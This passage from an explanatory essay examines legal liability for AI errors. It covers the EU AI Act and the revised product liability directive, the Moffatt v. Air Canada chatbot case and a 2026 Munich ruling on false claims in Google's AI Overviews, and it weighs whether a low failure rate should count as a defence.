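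High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. The invoice reader is not on the list. The Act requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, but it does not specify an appropriate level of accuracy. For many systems, the provider makes the first judgment, and a public authority may check it later. For some products, such as many medical devices, an independent body must assess the system before sale.

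The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

### When a product is defective

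The EU's revised product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, they must also consider whether it failed to prevent that harm. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

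The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. A published rate may influence what people expect, but the directive's introduction says that a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that every pacemaker in a series with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, without proof that the individual device had a flaw. The court reasoned that patients who depend on such devices are entitled to expect a very high level of safety.

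The directive would not help an underpaid supplier. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim.

### Two courts that judged a single answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. A linked page on the airline's website said the reduction could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

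In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline said it would comply, and the case did not go to a higher court.

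The German case concerns Google's AI Overviews, which confused two Munich publishers with unrelated businesses. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google suggested, the overview said the company was known for dubious practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers, so this was an extreme case of the unsupported claims counted in the audit of AI Overviews.

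On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each breach (LG München I, 2026). Search engines normally have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this rule did not protect Google because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview reworded and organised the material, and it included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Under the ordinary rule, the publishers might have had no effective remedy, since they could not sue the other websites for claims those websites had never made.

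Google argued that users know they must check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court answered that being able to check a statement does not usually free its author from liability, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google also pointed out that the overview had since changed. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because nobody could be certain the algorithms would not produce the false statements again.

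The publishers did not win on everything. For example, they had not shown that a claim about their work with a debt collector was false. The ruling is a preliminary order to stop and does not award damages.

A Google spokesperson quoted in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* said that the company invests heavily so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". This claim is about a rate, and it could be true even though the sentences about the publishers were false. According to the same report, the ruling is not yet final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) confirms that Google planned to appeal.

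### Whether a low failure rate is a defence

Whether a low rate helps a company depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Does a low failure rate help? |
|---|---|
| A supplier demands the rest of an unpaid invoice | No. The company owes the full amount, however it misread the page. |
| A court is asked to stop a false statement | Not in the Munich case. The court did not require any fault. |
| A person injured by a product demands compensation | Sometimes. The rate may affect what safety people can expect. |
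| A customer claims that a company was careless | Often. The rate can be evidence of reasonable care. |
| A regulator decides whether to allow a system | Yes, though it may still demand repairs. |

Air Canada might have done better if it had shown that it tested the chatbot and found few mistakes, but the tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Even good test results might not have been enough, since the correct answer was on the airline's website.

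The best argument for a general defence is that liability could keep a safer machine off the market. If a driverless-car company has to pay for every crash, while human drivers pay only when they are at fault, people may go on driving themselves and cause more crashes. The IIHS figures suggest that, with 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, the company could pay up to three times as much per crash as human drivers do and still pay no more per mile. Google made a similar argument in Munich, but the court found that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

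A general defence would also give companies less reason to improve. If the invoice company pays 20 euros for each misreading, its errors cost it an average of 20 cents per invoice at 99 percent accuracy and 2 cents at 99.9 percent. If the law excused its errors once it reached 99 percent, it would save nothing by improving further, and the suppliers would bear the cost of the remaining errors. This supports Cooper and colleagues' argument for strict liability for some harms. Compensating everyone affected costs less as the failure rate falls.

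A low failure rate should count when people decide whether to allow a system and whether its owner was careless. But it is a poor reason to leave a false statement uncorrected or an injured person without compensation.

Disclosing the failure rate helps only if the right person learns of it in time. Neither the publishers in Munich nor the child in front of the car ever agreed to a failure rate. An accuracy figure in the reader's manual doesn't help a supplier who never sees it.
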